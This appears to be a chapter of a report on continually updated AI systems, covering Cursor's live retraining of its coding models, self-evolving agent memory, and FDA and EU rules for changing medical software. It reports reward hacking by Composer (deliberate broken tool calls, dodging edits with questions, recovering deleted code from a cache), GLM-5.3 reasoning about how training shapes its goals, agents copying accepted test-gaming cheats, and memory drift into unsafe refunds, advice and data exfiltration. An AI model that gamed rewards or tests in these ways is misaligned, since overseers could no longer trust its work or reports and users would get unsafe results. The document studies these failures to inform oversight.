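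Users might also stop checking notices that appear often. Suppose an assistant lists sources under 40 of every 100 answers, and memory has made two of those 40 worse. A user would have to check 20 answers for each mistake she found, and she might well give up. The notice would help even less when the assistant fails to use a memory. If ChatGPT suggested a recipe without using its memory of a user's peanut allergy, the only clue would be a source missing from the list.

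A direct test would give people some answers that memory had made worse and some that it had improved, and show the sources to only half of the people. Researchers would have to count the good answers people rejected as well as the mistakes they caught. If they counted only the mistakes, showing the sources would look like a success even if it made people doubt every answer.

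## A coding assistant retrained every few hours

A notice about memory can point a user to the stored fact behind an answer, but nothing so specific exists when a developer changes the weights of a model that everyone shares. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has made such changes several times a day. It has trained two of its own models, Tab and Composer, on how people respond to them. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types. Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out requests, such as fixing a bug.

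### When Tab should show nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward signal can teach this. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

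0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is more than 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on any further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Researchers call training on a reward signal reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor uses a version that needs data from the current model. Each time Cursor adjusts the weights, the data it has already collected are out of date, so it has to give users the new checkpoint and collect more. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The three engineers wrote that most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to rate answers, and released a named model every few months.

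The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30, and reject 49 instead of 70.

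A programmer sees a bad Tab suggestion at once and can ignore it, like a useless button on an adaptive toolbar. Composer's mistakes can be much harder to spot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a set of test tasks drawn from the work of the company's own engineers with coding agents. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests.

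### The five-hour loop

Cursor first trains Composer in simulations, where the model attempts coding tasks in a copy of the working environment and receives a score. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated user is harder to get right. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage that uses real people:

1. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service and collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, from people's sessions with it.
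2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the weights to increase the reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes into service and the loop starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor used it for the version of Composer behind Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The engineers see the speed as a safeguard as well as a convenience, because training on sessions with an outdated version would make the model more likely to carry some behaviour past the point where it helped.

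Cursor hasn't said exactly what it rewards. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced, but he would not describe the reward signal when asked.

Live feedback is also harder to learn from than simulated scores. In a simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, so the software can compare attempts to distinguish a good one from a lucky one on an easy task. With a real user, the model gets one attempt and one reaction, and an unhappy reaction could mean the model did badly or the task was hard. Jackson and colleagues need large batches of sessions to see any progress. Failed experiments also matter more, because a real person receives the result. Cassano said a model therefore has to be good before live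 training begins, because otherwise people won't use it or give feedback.

Cursor tested live training on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, by giving different versions to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no starting rates, number of users or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much a programmer would have noticed. It also doesn't report whether programmers could predict the model better or caught more of its mistakes. The share of edits kept can't show whether they caught more mistakes, because a programmer may keep an edit either because it is correct or because she hasn't found the bug in it yet.

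### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

Training could produce this pattern without any intention on the model's part, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Suppose the model usually fails at one kind of task and occasionally makes a broken call instead of a proper attempt. Training penalises the failed attempts, which makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 100%, the broken calls become more likely even though nothing rewards them. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as bad examples. Its engineers don't explain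 how they found the fault.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Similarly, in the Tab example, showing nothing scores zero and showing a suggestion the user will probably reject scores less than zero. Showing nothing is fine for Tab because the user hasn't asked for a suggestion, but someone who asks Composer to fix a bug usually wants it fixed.

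Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, so it couldn't penalise every question. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate, but it hasn't published the change.

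This second fault could also have made some of Cursor's published measures look better. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and programmers keep 95% of the edits on easy requests and 50% of those on hard ones. They keep 86 of 100 edits. If the model starts answering every hard request with a question instead of an edit, they keep 76 of 80. The share of edits kept rises from 86% to 95%, even though programmers get ten fewer useful edits. Nothing suggests that this explains Composer 1.5's gains, but to rule it out, Cursor would need to report how often the model made edits as well as how often programmers kept them.

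### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since a flaw anywhere in how the product collects data and turns it into rewards could give it easy points. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, then increasing it by definition produces a better model. They therefore see each attempt at reward hacking as a way to find a flaw in the training system and fix it.

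That condition assumes away the problem, because reward hacking is possible only where the reward differs from what people want. Both of Composer's tricks depended on such a difference. In its accounts of its models, Cursor also credits users with finding few of the faults. The table adds cases from simulated training, reported in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* and in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's May 2026 announcement of the next model.

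| What the model learned to do | Kind of training | How Cursor found it | What Cursor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail | Live | Not explained | Counted them as bad examples |
| Ask questions to avoid risky edits | Live | Monitoring | Changed the reward function |
| Write long stretches of reasoning into code comments | Simulated | Monitoring | Added rewards for good behaviour |
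| Use only the terminal and ignore its other tools | Simulated | Monitoring | Added rewards for good behaviour |
| Recover deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it | Simulated | Automated monitoring tools | Not explained |

In the last example, Cursor had deleted features from working programs and asked Composer 2.5 to rebuild them. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the missing code. Monitoring tools exposed this without any help from users, so cheating in a simulation is easier to detect than the argument implies. Users did help expose the problem with clarifying questions, because the rate of edits fell in their sessions, but Cursor's staff still had to monitor that rate and recognise the fall as a fault.

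User feedback helps most with faults that annoy people straight away. Users can't object to a security hole they haven't noticed, and they may reward something that is bad for them, as ChatGPT users did with flattery in 2025. The speed of the loop probably makes this weakness worse. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug is found a week later, there could already be more than 30 newer versions. The discovery would then come too late to count against the version that wrote the bug, if Cursor trains each version only on fresh data. Cursor expects agents to work for longer before a user looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but let people judge a finished job.

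Live training has one clear advantage over simulation, because a model that learns from real sessions has no fake environment to detect. Cassano said that models can sometimes tell that they are in a fake environment, and then try tricks that earn a better reward there.

The assistant may still reason about the training itself. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally did so during routine tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Without any prompting, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the researchers warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals.

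Applying this to live retraining is speculative, because the study tested neither Composer nor any live training loop. A model retrained on its users' sessions would have good reason to treat any session as possible training. It might then avoid misconduct that users would notice and penalise, but it would not have the same reason to avoid misconduct they would miss. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for this kind of reasoning throughout training as well as in the final checkpoint. If a model never stopped training, they would have to keep looking for as long as it was in service.

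### Which version is in use

A new version every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports, would make about 1,750 versions a year. That is an upper limit, partly because Cursor holds back versions that do badly in tests. At full speed, a programmer could work with three versions in a single day. By the time an outside evaluator finished two weeks of tests, Cursor would have released about 67 newer versions.

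Most of these updates are probably too small for anyone to notice, which makes a gradual decline hard to catch. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, the model solves 600 of them, and each new version solves one fewer than the last. Chance alone could easily move the score by 15 tasks, so no version would look clearly worse than the one before it. After 30 days and 144 versions, the model would solve only 456. Comparing each version with a fixed, older one would reveal the decline much sooner, provided the test stayed the same. Cursor regularly updates CursorBench to keep up with how people use its product, so it would need to keep some older tasks for this comparison. Even if the score held steady, the model could make new mistakes in cases where programmers had learned to trust it, as with incompatible updates to a decision aid.

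Cursor's staff can at least run both versions and follow trends across all users. Outsiders can't repeat CursorBench because Cursor keeps it private, partly to stop its answers from leaking into training data. The test also reflects the work of one company's engineers, who may use the product differently from its customers. And if collecting the data, training and testing all fit into five hours, there is little time for an experienced person to try the new version and notice if something feels wrong. In OpenAI's review of its April 2025 update, only the people doing this kind of hands-on testing raised a concern. But a company that can release a version in hours should also be able to replace a bad one quickly.

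Users learn more about what happens to their data than to the model. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that Cursor doesn't train on users' data when Privacy Mode is on, but may train its models on their code, prompts and editor actions when it is off. Cursor's privacy policy, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, rules out training on what users type and what the software suggests unless users have explicitly agreed, users have reported the material to Cursor, or a security review has flagged it.

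Privacy Mode therefore lets a programmer keep her own work out of the training. The page doesn't offer a way to stay on one version of the model, so her assistant could still change in response to the behaviour of people who may not be much like her. Companies with secret code have the most reason to turn Privacy Mode on, and if they do, Composer learns mainly from everyone else.

Neither that page nor the post by Jackson and colleagues mentions a version number for each checkpoint or a notice when one replaces another. Users who have read the post know that Composer can change several times a day, but without a label or notice they could not tell when it had changed. The product's name is little help. outages.live's *Cursor* (2026), a report of a service fault, shows that Composer 2.5 was still in use under that name on 5 November, more than five months after its launch. Cursor's announcement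 of the model doesn't mention live retraining, but if Cursor did continue it at the same pace, more than 700 versions could have shared the name by then.

Labeling each response with the model version would be an easy improvement. If Composer suddenly got worse at database code, a programmer could check whether the model was new before blaming her own instructions, though the label wouldn't show what had changed. An evaluator could also state which version she had tested.

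### What came next

Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it. Cursor had already begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times as much total computing power. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, Cursor's engineers discovered a potential data problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent in August. The investigation doesn't by itself show that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

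Other companies have reasons to copy the method. Cassano thinks that any company with a product and enough AI use should train its own models. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure for training Composer 2, said in the same interview that his company helps many customers with reinforcement learning. He didn't say whether any of them retrain on live use. Meta and OpenAI have also trained on users' reactions, but the updates described earlier were separate releases that each company tested before launch.

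Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. As with decision aids personalised for each doctor, an evaluator who had tested one organisation's version would know little about another's. Each version could also change several times a day.

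## Agents that learn from their own experience

Composer changes because Cursor adjusts its weights. An agent can also change through the notes and tools it saves for later tasks, while its weights stay fixed.

Claude Code, a coding agent, starts each session without any context from earlier ones. Anthropic's documentation describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions. The user writes one kind, which makes that part of the agent adaptable, and Claude writes the other, called auto memory, from the user's corrections and preferences, which makes that part adaptive. Claude reads both at the start of every conversation, but it treats them as context and might not follow them.

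Anthropic also runs agents for other companies. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", which shares its name with ChatGPT's background process. Anthropic's version searches an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and methods that worked, then reorganises the agent's memory. The owner can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. Harvey, which uses these agents for legal work, found that they completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming, so companies have a strong reason to let agents learn this way.

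### Four ways to go wrong

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens to an agent's safety as it changes itself. They write one step of change as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is everything about the agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (how it divides a job into steps). After a task, a procedure f uses the record of what the agent did (τ) and the feedback it received (r) to produce the changed agent (θ′). Designers usually choose f to improve performance, so it protects safety only if the measure of performance includes safety. The researchers call a harmful, unintended change "misevolution", and they found it in all four parts of the agent.

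| What changed | How it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model trained on tasks it had generated itself | Safety declined in every model tested this way |
| Memory | A coding agent kept lessons from repairing software | Refusals of requests for malicious code: 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average, with no earlier rate for comparison |
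| Workflow | Software searched for the steps that scored best on coding problems | Refusals of requests for malicious code: 36.3% → 5.6% |

Only the first of these changes alters the weights. Two models gradually became less safe over 200 steps of training on their own tasks. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

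The tool problem is easy to overlook because the first task is harmless. An agent writes a program to unpack an archive into a folder, and it works. Later, someone asks the agent to unpack an archive that an attacker has built to write files elsewhere on the computer, and the program has no check for that. In the workflow experiment, the search produced a workflow that made three separate attempts and selected the best. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request could be the most harmful one. Even before the search, that agent had refused only about a third of such requests.

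### The agent that gave refunds

The researchers' example of a customer-service agent shows how an agent can learn the wrong lesson from real successes. The agent saved what it did for each simulated customer and the rating it received, and looked up similar cases when a new customer arrived. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings.

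An agent that has learned to associate refunds with high ratings may offer them to customers who haven't asked for them. The record it learned from was accurate, since the customer was pleased, but the rating left out the cost to the company. An overseer who had tested the agent five times and seen no decline would have had no reason to expect one on the sixth test.

To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 case histories by hand and added a new request to each. In one, a medical agent whose record favoured reassurance advised a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models of the time, agents given the record followed it and acted against someone's interests in 71.8% of cases on average, and they never acted this way without it. Telling them to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced this to 51.4%. The same instruction brought the coding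 agent's refusals back up from 54.4% to 66.9%.

The researchers wrote these histories to encourage such habits in the models, so the rates don't show how often a working agent would develop them. The coding result is more worrying in one respect, because its notes came from 50 ordinary software problems unrelated to malicious code.

### Users who reward shortcuts

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much biased feedback adds to the damage from misleading memories. It has 108 question-and-answer cases on subjects such as health, money and privacy, and 83 workflow cases in which an agent uses tools such as email. Each case starts with a mix of correct and misleading memories and has three rounds of related requests. After each round, the agent's response becomes a new memory. One version of the test also stores a simulated user's reaction with the response.

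The memories that mislead an agent are mostly true. For example, one note that coffee relieved a headache is unremarkable. After several such notes, the agent may recommend coffee as a treatment and give too little weight to medical caution, although none of the notes contains an instruction to do so.

The table shows the rates of unsafe responses in the third round, averaged across the nine models. The safety prompt told models not to follow errors or unsafe advice in their memories. The correction tool let them rewrite a misleading memory.

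| | No protection | Safety prompt | Correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 75% | 55% | 35% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 86% | 70% | 50% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 90% | 87% | 82% |

Most failures on questions came from the starting memories, since models already failed 76% of the time in the first round, before any feedback. Without feedback, the failure rate hardly changed over the three rounds. Feedback added about ten percentage points by the third round, and much more for some of the stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 55% to 80% and GPT-5's from 59% to 78%.

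The correction tool did better than the safety prompt, but in the question cases it came with web search, so some of its benefit there may be due to looking things up. Most models also became worse at identifying misleading memories over successive rounds.

The workflow results are weaker evidence about memory than they appear to be. When Xie and colleagues ran two of the models on those cases without memories, the models failed about as often. Qwen3-32B, for example, failed 89.2% of the time in the third round with or without memories. If the tasks themselves caused most of the failures, correcting the memories could not have helped much. On questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 55% of the time in the third round with memories and only 21% without them.

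The feedback was also very artificial. A language model played the user, under instructions to reinforce risky behaviour. The user complained of a wasted afternoon or a missed opportunity when the agent was careful, and was delighted when it took a shortcut. No user thanked the agent for a warning or came back to report that the advice had done harm. The workflow instructions even told agents that their memories came from trusted experts and should generally be followed.

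Real users sometimes reward bad advice. For example, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. But users also disagree with one another, and some notice when a shortcut goes wrong. The benchmark shows what consistently bad feedback can do to an agent, but a developer would need ratings from its own users to know how close their feedback is to the benchmark's.

### What an accepted cheat teaches

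An automatic test can give bad feedback too, and if agents share their work, one mistaken approval can influence many of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed, or they could cheat by making their code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

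Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing a cheat caused only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. A later experiment separated the two effects by planting accepted cheats in the record. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated,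 and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Developers therefore can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

Withdrawing approval helped only partly. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. The next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better.

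Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

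In a separate experiment with teams, the timing of a warning affected how many agents cheated. After a warning, 82% cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

The evidence that cheating persists through an agent's notes is weaker. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate without exposure. Notes can still pass on a cheat if an agent records it as worth keeping. A Google DeepMind agent saved a cheat in its memory for future runs, and the cheating spread through a shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

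### Reading and correcting the notes

Unlike retrained weights, Claude Code's notes are plain text that the user can open, edit or delete, according to MemoryPlugin's *Claude Code Memory, Explained*. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that Anthropic's dreaming process reads up to 100 past sessions and builds a new memory while leaving the original intact. An owner can therefore compare the two.

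Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, along with saved versions and a tested way to restore a safe one. For the refund agent, a log would let an overseer find the case from which it learned the habit. Deleting that entry might not be enough, since the agent could have added entries for later refunds that were also rated highly. Restoring the memory from round 50 would remove all of these entries, but also anything useful the agent had learned since.

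Readable notes are less useful for oversight if the agent doesn't act on them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the saved experience of agents built on four different designs in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. Performance usually dropped when they tampered with full records of past tasks, but often barely changed when they corrupted the short lessons drawn from those records or replaced them with strings of symbols. One design stored only short lessons. Removing them made that agent worse, but scrambling their content made little difference, so the agent seems to have benefited more from having notes than from their content.

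An overseer who finds a sensible lesson in the agent's notes therefore can't assume that the agent will follow it, and one who corrects a bad lesson has to test whether the behaviour changes. The content clearly mattered in MemEvoBench's question cases, where misleading memories made models much less safe. Those memories were directly relevant to the question, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that many short lessons were too vague to guide anyone.

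Checking notes only when the agent writes them can also miss harm that appears when the agent reuses them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe a user who asks a coding agent for a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and has the agent save this as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved procedure and sends the private files out. Without the saved procedure, the same request would have been safe.

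The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method of saving procedures, all using the same model. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and then did three harmless ones in a new session with only its saved procedures. All 21 wrote unsafe procedures, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Saving procedures improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious ones in 17. A company that checked only whether its agent was improving at its job could miss the increase in harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety.

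Mao and colleagues reduced the harm by checking procedures twice. When the agent writes a procedure, one model looks for unsafe passages, and a second can delete or narrow them but can't add anything. When a later task calls for a procedure, the software weighs its usefulness against its risk. It also retires procedures that keep leading to harm. These checks cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, but they also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A gentler version that first tested each repair on harmless tasks cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept performance within 1.3 points of that of an agent without the checks.

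Even good checks take a lot of work when every copy of an agent has its own notes. Claude Code's notes stay on one machine, so a programmer's laptop and desktop can hold different lessons about the same project. A company with 300 programmers and ten projects each would have 3,000 sets of notes. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines from the main file of each set, which could mean 600,000 lines to review. An evaluator who tests one copy also learns little about the others, as with personalised decision aids.

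If agents shared one set of notes, there would be less to read, but a bad entry could reach every agent at once. A company could keep each agent's ordinary lessons in separate notes and require a person to approve anything that agents share. Dreaming allows this kind of approval if the owner chooses to review changes.

An overseer can also set limits that don't depend on the notes. Anthropic recommends hooks for users who want to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. A hook is a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool. One that stops Claude Code from sending files outside the company would still work after the agent had saved a procedure for sending them. The overseer still couldn't predict everything the agent would try, but could rule out some outcomes in advance.

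## Medical devices that change after approval

An overseer can also require a developer to describe future changes in advance and agree on how to test them, as medical regulators already do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, including software that analyses scans or detects emergencies in intensive care. By June 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices.

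### Approving one version

The FDA traditionally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A company that wants to make a significant change usually has to apply again. This works well for a hip implant, but it discourages companies from improving software with new data. Most companies have therefore locked their models once the FDA authorised them.

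When a model is locked, the regulator's test results apply to the version doctors use. But the model can still lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change, and the FDA's database of adverse events may not show this. *AEGIS* points out that companies don't have to report a gradual decline as an adverse event.

### What a change plan contains

The FDA proposed a "predetermined change control plan" in 2019, and Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022. The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which remain in the FDA's August 2025 reissue of the guidance:

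- A description of the changes. It lists each one, how often the company expects to make it, whether software will apply it automatically, and whether it will affect every device or only some hospitals or patients.
- A protocol for making them. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with pass marks set in advance, and how the update will reach users.
- An impact assessment. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

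The company can then make any change on the list without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. If the new version fails its tests and the company can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it should record the result and not release that version. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell.

The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers and comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. The comparison with the original can expose a gradual decline.

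The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has a change plan. After an update, it should also describe what changed and how well the device now performs. The FDA suggests that companies consider whether users will see the version number when they review a result, whether users can decline an update, and whether the company will rerun earlier patients' data and tell doctors if the results differ in a way that matters. Rerunning the data and reporting such differences could help doctors most, because it would show them actual cases in which their old expectations no longer hold. But the FDA only suggests that companies consider this step, so they can decide against it.

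The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators agreed on principles for these plans in 2023. The principles call for planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

The FDA's invented examples show where a plan's limits might lie.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retrain it to reduce false alarms while still detecting emergencies about as well | Predict emergencies before they start |
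| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Run it on more smartphones with suitable cameras | Give results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain it for one group of patients at particular sites | Make the same change but test it against a different standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detect more misplaced tubes | Look for collapsed lungs too |

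In the first example, the company retrains the monitor and finds that it can now predict an emergency. The plan includes no method for testing predictions, so the company can't advertise the new ability without going back to the FDA.

### One planned update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and telling them apart sometimes takes a risky surgical biopsy. The first version, which the FDA authorised in 2024, used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air they can breathe out. If that information is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

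In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

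The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. Given the totals in the table, the second version must have corrected eight mistakes and introduced two, so its compatibility score is 220/222, or 0.99. Both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases in patients whose lungs still worked well, so a doctor who had learned not to rely on the software for these patients would still be right.

The update made the software slightly harder to predict in one way. Two patients with similar scans could get answers from different versions because only one had taken a breathing test. Of the 300 patients, 29 had no recorded breathing test result. The rule is simple, though, and a doctor who knows it can tell which version will be used.

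This is good evidence that the update did little harm, but weak evidence that it helped, since a split of eight to two could be due to chance. The researchers also reused the patients from the study that supported the first version's authorisation. Neither version was trained on their data, but developers can learn about a test set from earlier results, which may make later versions look better than they are.

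The pass mark was fairly generous. IMVARIA had to show that the second version was less than ten percentage points worse than the first, so an update that lost several points could pass if the test included enough patients. If IMVARIA compared each version only with the previous one, three updates that each lost nine points could reduce the detection rate from 41% to 14%. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by requiring every version to meet the original minimums, which are to detect more than 30% of IPF cases and correctly rule out IPF in more than 80% of the other patients.

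### Few plans, and little learning in use

Few companies use change plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The final guidance on these plans came out near the end of 2024, so use may still grow. The researchers concluded that something they had not identified was keeping companies from using the plans.

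Of the 43 plans, 74% described how the company would tell users about changes. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on labelling or instructions, which a busy doctor may not reread, and only 33% (about 11 of the 43 devices) would show a notice in the software itself. Some companies may have notification plans that they haven't made public. Even so, an update could follow an authorised plan without many of the device's users knowing about it.

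These figures don't distinguish devices that learn during use from those that engineers update occasionally. The FDA's guidance covers both. For software that applies its own changes, the FDA suggests limiting what the software can change, and says it will consider such plans case by case. But *AEGIS* reports that devices on the market are generally locked, and Fibresolve changed through a single planned update. Change plans therefore seem to have been used mainly for periodic updates, and they provide little evidence about how to oversee a device that learns continually.

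### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI in many fields and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including much medical software. A company must have such a system assessed again after a "substantial modification". As in the United States, changes that the company described at the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also doesn't match any single concept in the EU's separate law on medical devices, so a company may have to judge the same update by two standards.

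The cost of reassessment often leads companies to sell static models, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change plans to the EU's medical device law too. The plans would cover only changes that a company can foresee when it applies, and changes to innovative products are often hard to foresee.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. For example, if software underestimates the risk of a disease in young women, doctors order fewer tests for them and find fewer cases. When the software retrains on those records, the disease looks even rarer. Testing a sample of young women regardless of what the software recommends would expose the mistake.

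Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. An update can make the overseers' understanding out of date, so this duty is harder to meet when a company changes a system without telling them.

Nobody yet knows how well these rules work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

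### Should a model stay fixed?

The main argument for fixed models is that a test result applies only to the version tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges the FDA's approach sound for current devices because most use fixed algorithms that experts can examine. Updates can also make previously correct answers wrong.

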